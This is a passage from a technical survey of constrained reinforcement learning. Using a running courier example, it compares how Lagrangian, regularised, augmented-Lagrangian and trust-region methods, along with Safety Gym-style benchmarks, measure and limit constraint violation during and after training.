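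In a small problem with a known model, the operator can average the iterates' occupancy measures and derive one policy with the same expected cost. Averaging neural network weights does not generally produce such a policy. Most people deploy the last iterate, which the theorem does not cover. If the courier's training stops at a random point in the cycle, the deployed policy has a one-in-five chance of being "always fast", and longer training does not reduce that chance.

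### Two ways to add up violations

The same distinction applies to harm during training. Over $K$ rounds, the signed violation and the positive-part violation are

$$V_{\pm}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(J_C(\pi_k) - d\bigr), \qquad V_{+}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl[J_C(\pi_k) - d\bigr]_+ .$$

The two totals often go by other names. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses "soft" and "hard" violation, and Müller and colleagues use "weak" and "strong" regret. Any upper bound on $V_+$ also holds for $V_\pm$, but a bound on $V_\pm$ may not hold for $V_+$, because slack in one round can cancel an excess in another. The two totals can differ widely, as they do in the courier's run.

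| Part of the run | Fast rounds | Signed violation | Positive-part violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 13 rounds | 13 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Each later cycle of 5 rounds | 1 | 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 0 | 0.8 |
| First 1,000 rounds | 210 | 10 | 168 |
| First 10,000 rounds | 2,010 | 10 | 1,608 |

After the first few rounds, the cumulative signed violation stays close to 10, so it is sublinear, meaning that its average per round goes to zero. The cumulative positive-part violation grows by 0.16 per round on average, so it is not sublinear.

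Cancellation can also make the reward look better than it should, because an unsafe policy can earn more than the best feasible one, and this surplus offsets losses in other rounds. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) uses the fact that the surplus in any round is at most $\lambda^*$ times the excess cost. In the courier example, $\lambda^* = 1$ and the surplus reaches this maximum, since a fast round earns 0.8 more than the best feasible policy and exceeds the cost limit by 0.8.

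### The question left open in 2020

Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms for agents that start without knowing the transition probabilities, rewards or costs, and learn them over $K$ episodes. All four algorithms are optimistic, meaning they plan as if uncertain quantities had favourable values, so the agent tries actions it knows little about.

| Algorithm | What it computes in each episode | Violation bound of order $\sqrt{K}$ |
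|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | A linear programme covering every plausible model | Positive-part |
| OptCMDP-bonus | A smaller linear programme, with a bonus for rarely tried actions | Positive-part |
| OptDual-CMDP | The best policy for the current multiplier | Signed |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | One policy update at the current multiplier | Signed |

All four bounds grow at the same rate in $K$, but the linear programmes have the stronger guarantee. Each linear programme includes the cost limit as a constraint, so its policy is feasible in the optimistic model. The policy can exceed the true limit by at most the model's error in estimating its cost. These errors shrink as data accumulates, so the bound holds without safe rounds to cancel them.

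Knowing the environment better does not remove the problem for Lagrangian methods. The courier in the table above knows every reward and cost, and still goes fast in one round out of five. Müller and colleagues attribute the cancellation to oscillation in the optimisation method rather than to a weakness in the proofs.

However, the linear programmes become very large, especially the one covering every plausible model, whose size grows with the square of the number of states. Efroni and colleagues therefore considered the Lagrangian algorithms more practical, and left open whether these algorithms could also have a positive-part bound.

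### A first answer, with a known safe policy

*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) proved a bound of order $\sqrt{K}$ on the sum of the positive parts of the constraint violations for a Lagrangian algorithm, OptAug-CMDP. The algorithm stops the oscillation by adding a quadratic penalty on the constraint to the Lagrangian.

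The algorithm needs more than the Slater condition, because the designer must know a strictly feasible policy and its slack, or at least a lower bound on that slack. The agent first runs this policy for a number of episodes to learn about the environment. When the slack is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of episodes in this phase. In the paper's example, a race car must stay on the track, and a policy of driving very slowly would be strictly feasible.

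Each later episode also takes a lot of computation, because with the quadratic penalty the algorithm has to solve a series of MDPs to find one policy. In a 2024 follow-up paper, an overlapping team sought a bound for the primal-dual update, which takes less computation.

### How regularisation steadies the last policy

The 2024 method adds an entropy bonus with weight $\tau$ for the policy and a quadratic term with weight $\mu$ for the multiplier. Müller and colleagues set the two weights equal. The courier example shows what the terms do. Let $\theta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds of going fast. The regularised updates are

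$$
\begin{aligned}
\theta &\leftarrow (1 - \eta\tau)\,\theta + \eta\,(1 - \lambda),\\
\lambda &\leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; (1 - \eta\mu)\,\lambda + \eta\,(p - 0.2)\bigr).
\end{aligned}
$$

With $\tau = \mu = 0$, these are ordinary primal-dual updates, and for small learning rates the courier circles the solution without approaching it. The factors $1-\eta\tau$ and $1-\eta\mu$ shrink both variables slightly at every step, which damps the motion so that the courier spirals inwards.

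The courier does not settle at the limit, though. The multiplier can stay constant only if excess cost replaces what the shrinking removes, which requires

$$p = 0.2 + \mu\lambda.$$

The final policy therefore exceeds the limit by $\mu\lambda$. Solving this together with the condition for $\theta$ gives the following results for small learning rates.

| $\tau = \mu$ | Final probability of going fast | Excess over the limit | Size of each swing relative to the last |
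|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never settles | – | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.201 | 0.001 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 0.210 | 0.010 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 0.308 | 0.108 | 26% |

More regularisation makes the policy settle sooner but at a less safe point. The designer can compensate by giving the algorithm a stricter limit than the real one. With $\tau = \mu = 0.1$, a limit of 0.086 makes the courier settle at exactly 0.2. The right correction depends on the final multiplier, which the designer does not know in advance. Using an upper bound on the multiplier makes the limit at least as strict as needed.

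The entropy bonus causes a separate loss of reward, because it also makes the policy spread probability over pointless actions. Müller and colleagues bound this loss by $\tau H \ln A$ for episodes of $H$ steps with $A$ actions. With $\tau = 0.01$, the bound is about 0.07 for an episode of ten deliveries with two possible routes each.

They prove that with suitable settings, the last iterate comes within $\varepsilon$ of both the constraint limit and the best feasible reward after a number of steps proportional to $\varepsilon^{-10}$. When the agent must also learn the environment, the positive-part violation over $K$ episodes grows at most as fast as $K^{0.93}$. This was the first sublinear bound of its kind for an efficient primal-dual algorithm, but it is weak. After a million episodes, $K^{0.93}/K$ is about 0.38, and reducing it tenfold would take roughly $10^{14}$ times as many episodes.

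The simulation compared the regularised method with the unregularised one of Efroni and colleagues. It used a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps, in which the reward conflicted with the constraint so that oscillation could occur. The results for each algorithm were averaged over five runs of the best of six settings. The unregularised method kept swinging in and out of violation, so its positive-part violation grew linearly, while the regularised method's swings died down. The unregularised method looked better when measured by signed violation.

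Changing the learning rate altered how quickly the unregularised method oscillated but not how widely. In the courier example, a small learning rate shared by the policy and the multiplier likewise determines how fast the pair goes round the circle but not the circle's size. The plots used tuned settings because the theorem's settings would need very many episodes to show any benefit. The simulation is therefore good evidence that regularisation damps the oscillations, but it does not test the $K^{0.93}$ rate.

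### Dual descent

Dual descent can also produce a good final policy, by focusing on finding the right multiplier. It fixes the multiplier, trains the policy until it is nearly optimal for that multiplier, and only then adjusts the multiplier. At the end, it returns a policy computed for the final multiplier.

For the courier, this works only with the entropy bonus, which makes the best policy vary smoothly with the multiplier. Near $p = 0.2$, an error of 0.01 in the multiplier changes $p$ by about 0.016 if $\tau = 0.1$ and by about 0.16 if $\tau = 0.01$. A smaller $\tau$ loses less reward but requires a more accurate multiplier.

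Lu and colleagues prove that dual descent with regularised multipliers needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ policy-gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. They then remove the inner training loop. If the multiplier moves only slightly, the previous policy is already close to the best one for the new multiplier, so a single policy update is enough. The resulting primal-dual method has a rate of $\varepsilon^{-5}$, which improves to $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ if the first policy is accurate enough. Two policy updates per multiplier update bring the exponent to −2.75, and three bring it to −2.375.

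| Method | Evaluations needed for error $\varepsilon$ | Growth when $\varepsilon$ halves |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, regularised primal-dual | $\varepsilon^{-10}$ | 1,024 times |
| Lu and colleagues, augmented Lagrangian | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | 64 times |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update per multiplier update | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ | 32 times |
| The same with an accurate first policy | $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ | 11 times |
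| Lu and colleagues, dual descent with inner loop | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 4 times |

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The three dual-descent results assume the Slater condition, finitely many states and actions, and exact evaluation of each policy. Many earlier results with fast rates also assumed that an episode can start in any state, which is false for a delivery robot that always starts at its depot. Moskovitz and colleagues avoid that assumption by using optimistic updates, but their proof gives no convergence rate.

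Lu and colleagues tested their method on a problem almost identical to the courier's, with two actions and a limit of 0.3 on the probability of the rewarding one. An ordinary primal-dual method oscillated throughout 1,000 iterations. Theirs, with $\tau = \mu = 0.01$, converged, and the reported violation and loss of reward both went to zero, although by the formula above these settings should leave an excess of about 0.01.

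A more accurate final policy can require more violation during training. The proof for the $\varepsilon^{-5}$ method uses a multiplier learning rate proportional to $\varepsilon^4$. The method also shrinks the multiplier at each step, which does not help it rise. The start-up debt from the previous section, the multiplier's rise divided by its learning rate, is therefore proportional to $\varepsilon^{-4}$. If the multiplier starts at zero, halving the final error multiplies this minimum violation by 16. The violation is harmless in a simulator but could cause harm if the agent learns on real streets.

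### The augmented Lagrangian

With a quadratic penalty of strength $\beta$, the augmented Lagrangian method in effect charges the policy a price of

$$\bigl[\lambda + \beta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\bigr]_+$$

per unit of cost, so the price rises at once when the policy exceeds the limit. An inner loop finds a nearly optimal policy under this rule, and the algorithm then raises $\lambda$ by $\beta/2$ times the remaining excess.

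The courier's best policy is the one at which the price equals 1, which is $p = 0.3$ when $\beta = 10$ and $\lambda = 0$. The multiplier then rises to 0.5, and the next two policies are $p = 0.25$ and $p = 0.225$, with the excess halving each time. Unlike in the ordinary method, the last iterate converges to the limit, and it does so without the bias of an entropy bonus. Every policy along the way exceeds the limit, but the total excess is only 0.2, compared with 10.4 in the first 13 rounds of the ordinary run. This total counts only the policy at the end of each inner loop, whereas an agent that learns from experience would also run the policies in between.

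Lu and colleagues prove that the method needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ multiplier updates. Each inner loop takes many policy updates, which brings the total to $\varepsilon^{-6}$. The proof assumes that every state has a nonzero probability of being the starting state, and the bound gets much worse as the smallest of these probabilities shrinks. They name this as a main limitation.

Lu and colleagues compared several last-iterate methods on Cliff World, a grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling into a chasm. The augmented Lagrangian and two earlier regularised methods converged without noticeable oscillation. ReLOAD, Moskovitz and colleagues' optimistic method, oscillated rapidly before converging, and Müller and colleagues' 2024 method did not reach the best policy. For each method, Lu and colleagues chose the settings with the best reward among those whose final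 policy came within 0.001 of satisfying the constraint. The comparison is therefore informative about final policies, but not about how much an untuned method would violate the constraint.

The guarantees weaken when a simpler function replaces the table of action probabilities. For policies built from a fixed set of features, the augmented-Lagrangian proof requires an approximation error of order $\varepsilon^{16}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a constant factor of 1, the error must be about $10^{-16}$, which is close to the rounding error of standard computer arithmetic. The proof in the later dual-descent paper by Lu and colleagues requires only $\varepsilon^4$, or $10^{-4}$ for the same values. Neither proof covers general neural networks. On simulated robots, the augmented Lagrangian performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian, which has no such guarantee.

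### Keeping the multiplier running after training

In state augmentation, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the multiplier $\lambda$ an input to the policy, alongside the state, instead of looking for a single good policy. During training, the algorithm samples many values of $\lambda$ and learns the best behaviour for each, which is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. After deployment, the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, measures its cost, updates $\lambda$ by the usual rule, and continues with the behaviour for the new value.

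Their theorem covers the agent's actual trajectory. With probability 1, the trajectory's long-run average cost satisfies the constraint, and its expected average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best, where $B$ is the largest difference between one step's cost and the limit. This is the same bound as for the average over training, but the average is now taken during use. The theorem assumes the Slater condition, exactly optimal behaviour for each multiplier, and an unbiased cost estimate from each period. It also requires the multiplier updates to continue for as long as the agent runs, since stopping at any one multiplier could leave the agent with a bad policy.

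The trained courier goes fast when $\lambda < 1$ and slowly when $\lambda > 1$. If $\lambda$ changes after every delivery, the courier settles into going fast on one delivery in every five. Any ten consecutive deliveries then include exactly two fast ones, so the courier meets a limit of 2 on each day's total. A courier who goes fast at random with probability 0.2 breaks that limit on about a third of days.

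The published algorithm, however, starts with $\lambda = 0$ when the agent is deployed, so with $\eta = 0.1$ the courier first goes fast 13 times in a row on real streets. Starting near the right multiplier avoids most of this. Updating $\lambda$ only once every 100 deliveries also makes each fast period last 100 deliveries, even though the long-run average is the same.

An agent that keeps updating its multiplier can also respond to changes after training. *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (2026) applies this approach to programs that control mobile-phone networks, and contrasts it with a primal-dual method that discards the multiplier once training ends. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) extends it to groups of agents, each with its own copy of the multiplier, and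 proves that the copies stay close under mild conditions on the communication network and the learning rates.

### Faster bounds without cancellation

By 2026, primal-dual methods had caught up with linear programming in the growth rate of their positive-part violation. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) proves a bound of order $\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithmic factors, even if the rewards and costs change arbitrarily between episodes. The result does not need the Slater condition, and the algorithm's computing time does not depend on the number of states.

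It does need the rewards, costs and transition probabilities to be linear in a known set of features. The agent also sees the complete reward and cost functions after each episode, including their values for actions it did not take. In their survey of recent results, Yu and colleagues list two other results from 2026 with positive-part bounds of order $\sqrt{K}$, one for problems small enough to store in tables and one for linear problems with fixed reward and cost distributions.

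Pandit and colleagues avoid cancellation by computing a new multiplier in each round instead of learning it from past violations. They study contextual bandits, in which the agent sees some information, takes one action and receives the outcome, and the action doesn't affect later rounds. The algorithm estimates the cost of every action, then searches for the smallest multiplier that brings the policy's estimated cost within the limit. If the estimated cost jumps from above the limit to below it at some multiplier, the algorithm mixes the policies on either side of the jump.

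With accurate estimates, the courier would go fast with probability 0.2 from the start. The multiplier depends on current estimates, so it doesn't accumulate past excess. The remaining violation comes from estimation errors, as it does with linear programming. In tests on choosing controllers for a simulated quadrotor and a simulated building, this method had between a ninth and a sixth of the violation of methods that learn from signed violation, and earned similar or better rewards. Extending it to problems with many steps is harder, because the agent would have to estimate the long-run cost of every candidate policy before choosing one.

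### What a sublinear bound still permits

If the positive-part violation summed over $K$ episodes is at most $V$, then at most $V/\varepsilon$ episodes can exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$ or more. Müller and colleagues therefore interpret their result as approximate safety in most episodes. For a million episodes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a bound of exactly $\sqrt{K}$ allows up to 10,000 such episodes, or 1 per cent. A bound of exactly $K^{0.93}$ allows 3.8 million, which is uninformative because it exceeds the total number of episodes. The constants in the actual theorems make both figures larger.

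The violations can continue forever. A courier who always goes fast in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and slowly otherwise, has a positive-part violation of about $0.8\sqrt{K}$. Every policy can also exceed the limit. If the probability of going fast in round $k$ is $0.2 + 0.1/\sqrt{k}$, the total violation is still only about $0.2\sqrt{K}$.

When the excesses are small like these, training with a stricter limit can keep most episodes within the original one. If the cumulative violation is bounded by exactly $\sqrt{K}$ over a million episodes, tightening the limit by 0.03 would leave at most about 3 per cent of episodes above the original limit, but the policies would lose some reward.

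The total also treats one episode with an excess of 100 as equal to 1,000 episodes with an excess of 0.1. That may be reasonable for energy use, but not if the large excess represents a fatal accident. Because the total adds up expected costs, an individual episode can still exceed the limit under a feasible policy.

Even with a better algorithm, an agent that starts with no knowledge of the environment cannot avoid all of this violation. As Müller and colleagues point out, it must try an action at least once to learn that the action is unsafe. Algorithms that aim for zero violation therefore need further assumptions, such as access to a policy already known to be safe.

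## How much violation benchmarks have measured

Most evidence on how often neural network agents exceed their limits comes from simulated robots. Lagrangian agents exceed the limit in almost no training episodes on some tasks and in nearly all on others. Many published tables report only the cost of the final policy, so they don't show how often the agent exceeded the limit during training.

### The Safety Gym protocol

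Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym in 2019, and a lot of later work copies its design. A simulated robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box to targets, one after another. The arena also contains things to avoid, such as hazardous zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects. Three robots (a simple one called Point, a wheeled Car and a four-legged Doggo), three tasks and two densities of hazards make 18 constrained environments. The layout changes every episode, so the agent cannot memorise a safe path.

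The cost is 1 for a step with any kind of unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the limit on total cost per episode is 25, so a feasible policy can have unsafe interactions in up to 2.5 per cent of steps on average.

The protocol measures the final policy's return and cost, as well as the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. A cost rate of 0.025 means that the average cost per training episode equaled the limit.

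Ray and colleagues expected the cost rate to be controversial. They argue that a lower rate means fewer unsafe things happened, and that runs of different lengths can be compared by their rates. The rate counts every unit of cost, including those below the limit, because equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk. They concede that a run with wide swings can have the same cost rate as a steady one. The rate is 0.025 whether episode costs alternate between 0 and 50 or stay at 25. Like the signed violation, the cost rate lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones.

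The overall cost rate can also hide early violations if a long safe period follows them. If an agent trains for 2 million steps at a cost rate of 0.1 and then for 8 million at 0.005, its overall rate is 0.024. This is within the limit of 0.025, although the rate was four times the limit for the first fifth of training.

### Low cost at the price of low reward

Ray and colleagues compared two Lagrangian methods with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which tries to satisfy the constraint at every policy update. The table gives averages over the 18 environments, each as a percentage of the result for unconstrained PPO. Violation here means how far the final policy exceeds the limit.

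| Algorithm | Final return | Final violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |

The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the final violation but lost two thirds to three quarters of the return. CPO kept most of the return, but more than half of the violation remained. This result contradicted the original CPO paper, and Ray and colleagues attributed it to approximation errors in CPO's updates on these harder tasks.

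The Lagrangian methods may appear safe partly because their robots do little. Unconstrained PPO learned to walk with the Doggo robot, but PPO-Lagrangian earned 0 per cent of its return and TRPO-Lagrangian about 5 per cent. A robot that gets nowhere meets few hazards, so its low cost is weak evidence that it learned to avoid them.

These relative cost rates don't show whether training met the limit even on average. A ratio of 24.5 per cent means an average cost of 24.5 per episode, just inside the limit, if unconstrained PPO incurs a cost on 10 per cent of steps, but 49 if it does so on 20 per cent.

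Later results suggest that CPO's failure depends on the task. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* reports final costs on Safety-Gymnasium, which succeeded Safety Gym and added tasks where a robot must run without breaking a speed limit. CPO's final cost was above the cost limit of 25 on all eight navigation tasks and below it on all six speed-limit tasks. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit on five navigation tasks and one speed-limit task. Its costs also varied widely. On one button-pressing task with the Car robot, the mean was 55.5 and the standard deviation was 89.6.

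In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of robots and found the same trade-off as in 2019. Lagrangian methods were safer, and CPO-type methods kept more reward. They set the cost limit to zero, and neither family reliably reached it. A zero limit is an odd test of a multiplier because cost can never fall below zero, so the ordinary update can raise the multiplier but never lower it.

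PPO-Lagrangian was still conservative in a 2026 benchmark, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues), which compared eight algorithms on eight tasks at three difficulty levels. Its final policy met the limit in 96 per cent of the 24 cases, more than any other algorithm's, but had the highest reward among the safe policies in only two. P3O, which raises a penalty coefficient when the agent violates the constraint, was safe in 71 per cent of cases and had the highest reward among the safe policies in eight.

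### The trade-off at many multipliers

A single cost limit gives only one point on the trade-off between reward and cost. Spoor and colleagues mapped much more of this trade-off on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four in navigation and four with speed limits. In the navigation tasks, agents incur costs by touching or displacing hazards and by leaving safe regions, and the scale of these costs depends on the task (*SB-TRPO*, 2025).

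For each task, Spoor and colleagues trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds for each. They also tested the ordinary multiplier update, a PID update and a fixed multiplier chosen for the limit, each at two limits. In total, they ran 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each, and averaged return and cost over the last 5 per cent of each run.

Plotting return against cost for the fixed multipliers gives an estimate of the frontier $F$, the highest return achievable at each cost. In a task where the robot circles inside a boundary, return climbs steeply until cost reaches about 20 and then levels off. In a button-pressing task, the frontier is nearly straight. For a one-legged hopper, it is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

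The true frontier over all policies is concave, so it never becomes steeper as cost rises. The hopper's curve does, so it cannot be the true frontier. Its second steep part must come from limits on what the networks could represent, limits on what was learned with PPO, or the smoothing of the curve.

The right multiplier also varied widely, even though Spoor and colleagues rescaled the gradients to make multipliers comparable between tasks. For a limit of 25, they chose values from 0.73 to 4.33. On the goal-reaching task PointGoal1, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 raised the multiplier from 2.31 to 4.67.

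### Limits still broken at the end of training

Each method was tested 16 times, on eight tasks with two cost limits each. The table counts the tests in which mean cost over the last 5 per cent of training exceeded the limit.

| Multiplier | Tests above the limit | Largest excess, relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 7 of 16 | 27% |
| Ordinary update | 4 of 16 | 11% |
| PID update | 7 of 16 | 175% |

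The largest excess was on PointGoal1 with a limit of 10. The PID agents had a mean cost of 27.47 and a return of 22.34, while agents trained with the ordinary update had a cost of 9.06 and a return of 6.62. Raising the limit to 25 increased the PID agents' cost only to 30.84.

The settings probably explain much of this. Spoor and colleagues used an integral gain of 0.0001, while the ordinary update had a learning rate of 0.035, which is 350 times as large. With this gain, raising the multiplier from its initial value of 1 to 4.67 requires a total excess of about 36,700. If the multiplier changed once per 20,000-step batch, each run had 1,750 updates, and the multiplier could reach 4.67 by the end of training only if the excess averaged about 21 per update. The mean cost would then be about three times the limit.

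Spoor and colleagues counted a method as the winner if it had the highest return among those whose mean cost met the limit. No method won throughout, and the winner on a given task often changed with the limit. They attribute this to the slope of the frontier of return against cost. A method that settles slightly below the limit gives up a lot of return where the frontier is steep, but little where it is flat.

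That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out others. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one set of PID gains, and a different set might have changed the ranking. Some of the wins may also be due to chance. On the circling task with a limit of 10, the three mean returns were 43.4, 42.4 and 41.3, with standard deviations of 3 to 5 across seeds. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, no method won because all three exceeded the limit, two by about 0.5 and the PID update by almost 6.

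A method can also meet the limit on average while individual runs break it. Spoor and colleagues therefore ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

### Costs during training

Measuring only the last 5 per cent of a run leaves out the early rounds, when a multiplier that starts too low has yet to rise. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* reports the share of episodes over the whole training run whose cost exceeded the limit. Its tests used three robots on four tasks, with five seeds each. The table shows six of the twelve robot-task combinations, with PPO as the learning algorithm.

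| Robot and task | Over the limit, ordinary update | Over the limit, PID update | Mean cost, ordinary update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, reach goals | 0.4% | 0.3% | 4.7 |
| Ant, circle | 14% | 11% | 17.3 |
| Car, circle | 47% | 53% | 33.5 |
| Car, reach goals | 65% | 62% | 40.1 |
| Racecar, push | 58% | 71% | 35.5 |
| Racecar, press buttons | 97% | 97% | 90.5 |

With the ordinary update, the two wheeled robots exceeded the limit in 47 to 97 per cent of episodes across their eight tasks. PID control did not consistently change the share of episodes over the limit. The paper's controller lowered it on all twelve tasks, but the wheeled robots still exceeded the limit in 21 to 81 per cent of episodes.

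These shares overstate how often the agent ran an infeasible policy, because a feasible policy can still exceed the limit in individual episodes. On the Car's circling task, TRPO with PID control exceeded the limit in 41 per cent of episodes, but its mean cost over training was 24.2, below the apparent limit of 25.

Tomilin and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging a policy's cost over episodes before comparing it with the limit. They then add up only the excess over the limit and divide by the limit and the length of training. The result is the average positive-part violation as a fraction of the limit, so a score of 0.5 means that the excess averaged half the limit. They calculated it for four methods on the easiest version of each task, with ten seeds and 500 million steps per run.

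On a task where a humanoid robot must stay under a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and P3O all exceeded the limit during training, but their final policies were safe. P3O's average excess during training was larger than the limit itself. A fourth method, FOCOPS, stayed within the limit throughout but barely learned the task.

PID control did better in this comparison than in the other two. It produced less violation than the ordinary update on every task where either method violated the constraints. The studies used different gains, tasks and training lengths, so their results don't conflict, but they show that PID control does not always help.

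*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) argues that one long violation is worse than many brief ones with the same total cost. It measures the longest run of unsafe steps as a fraction of the episode, then averages the worst tenth of the results for each third of training.

On the hardest navigation task, CPO and a risk-averse Lagrangian method called WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, the longest unsafe stretches covered about 20 per cent of an episode for CPO and 50 per cent for WCSAC. But WCSAC's final policy had a mean cost of only 0.01, while CPO's had a mean cost of 8.28, above the limit of 5. A designer who needs a safe final policy would therefore choose WCSAC, but might prefer CPO if the concern is prolonged violations during training.

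The courier example shows how much the measured violation depends on the measure used. Suppose each of the 1,000 rounds is one delivery, so the courier goes fast 210 times, including on the first 13 deliveries. Another courier goes fast with probability 0.21 on every delivery. The limit for both is 0.2.

| Measure | Courier who swings | Courier who is steady |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost, as in the cost rate | 0.21 | 0.21 |
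| Share of deliveries with cost over the limit | 21% | about 21% |
| Mean excess of each policy's expected cost | 0.168 | 0.01 |
| Longest run of fast deliveries | 13 | about 4 |

The first two measures are the same for both couriers. The third differs because the first courier's policies are much further from feasible, and the fourth differs because the fast deliveries come in longer runs.

### Seeds, tuning and simulated harm

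Many of these comparisons use few runs. Ray and colleagues and Eckel and colleagues used three seeds. Tomilin and colleagues trained every algorithm with 20 seeds to measure how much the number of seeds matters. The 95 per cent confidence interval was on average about ±40 per cent of the mean with three seeds and about ±22 per cent with five. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

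Three seeds are enough to detect the largest differences. Ray and colleagues found that CPO's final violation, averaged over 18 environments, was more than 20 times that of either Lagrangian method, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Results from so few seeds are much less informative about the small differences between multiplier updates.

Tuning can change the ranking too. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 on a pushing task, the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and P3O rose from 25–34 to about 81, exceeding that of FOCOPS. Final costs were less sensitive to tuning. Those of PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and FOCOPS stayed close to the limit across most of the settings tried. The evidence that Lagrangian methods usually finish near their limit is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much reward they must lose.

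Measured violation also depends on the chosen limit. On two of the eight tasks, no method exceeded the limit during training, and even unconstrained PPO finished below it. Averaging such tasks with harder ones makes every method look safer.

None of the costs measures real injury or damage, and Safety Gym's limit of 25 does not come from any estimate of acceptable risk. The simulator records every unsafe step, whereas a physical robot's sensors may miss some. Researchers can use the results to compare how often algorithms touch hazards on the same task, but not to predict an accident rate.

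Benchmarks also leave out the violations that occur during tuning. Spoor and colleagues needed 250 runs per task to map the effect of fixed multipliers, and tuning a physical robot this way would incur the violations from every run.

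## Methods that try to hold the limit throughout training

A Lagrangian agent can start with almost no knowledge of its environment, because it learns what is dangerous by incurring costs. A method that keeps every policy feasible from the first episode must get some of that knowledge elsewhere, usually from a known safe policy or a model of the environment.

### Why safe learning needs prior knowledge

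Suppose the courier arrives in an unfamiliar city with two routes, east and west. In one possible city, the east route has cost 1 and the west route has cost 0. In another, the costs are reversed, and the courier cannot tell the two cities apart before making a delivery. If expected cost is limited to 0.2, a policy that is feasible in both cities must choose each route with probability at most 0.2. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so no such policy exists. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) state the general conclusion in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* that without prior knowledge about safety, no guarantee is possible for the first step of learning or any later step.

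Now suppose the courier knows that the west route has no cost. If the limit of 0.2 applies to expected cost, the courier can take the east route with probability 0.2 in every episode. This policy is feasible in both cities, and the courier learns the east route's cost after five episodes on average. If the limit applies to each delivery instead, the courier can never try the east route, because a single attempt would break the limit in one of the cities. A known safe action is therefore enough for learning under an expected-cost limit, but learning under a step-by-step limit requires information about the untried action itself.

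Roderick and colleagues provide such information through analogies. They compare the agent to a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground. If the agent knows that its movements have the same effect on the practice rope as on a high one, it can learn about the high rope without stepping onto it. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) instead uses a rough model that gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. If the true next state is always in the set, an action that is safe for every member of the set is safe in reality. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) lists other sources of knowledge, including expert demonstrations, a teacher who can intervene, and simulation.

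A guarantee may also cover only one step at a time. If an agent is safe with probability 0.999 at each step, independently of the other steps, it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without an accident. Roderick and colleagues therefore require a high probability of safety over the entire run.

### Constrained trust-region updates

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced in a paper of the same name, takes the limit into account in every policy update. It considers only policies close to the current one and picks the best of those that it predicts to be feasible. With $A_R$ and $A_C$ for the reward and cost advantages under the current policy $\pi_k$, the update solves

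$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_\pi\quad & \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[A_R(s,a)\bigr]\\
\text{subject to}\quad & J_C(\pi_k) + \tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[A_C(s,a)\bigr] \le d,\\
& \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta.
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line defines the trust region. $\bar D_{KL}$ measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones, averaged over the states that the current policy visits.

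The cost prediction uses the new policy's actions but the old policy's states, because the agent has data only from the old policy. Suppose the courier incurs a cost of 1 only if it takes the shortcut at both of two successive junctions, with probabilities $x$ and $y$, so the expected cost is $xy$. At $x = y = 0.4$ it is 0.16, and raising both probabilities to 0.45 gives a predicted cost of exactly 0.2. The true cost is $0.45^2 = 0.2025$, because the new policy also reaches the second junction more often. The error is the product of the two changes, $0.05^2$, so halving the step would cut it to a quarter. The next update starts from the new policy's measured cost, so these errors do not accumulate.

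Achiam and colleagues bound the cost of the new policy in the worst case:

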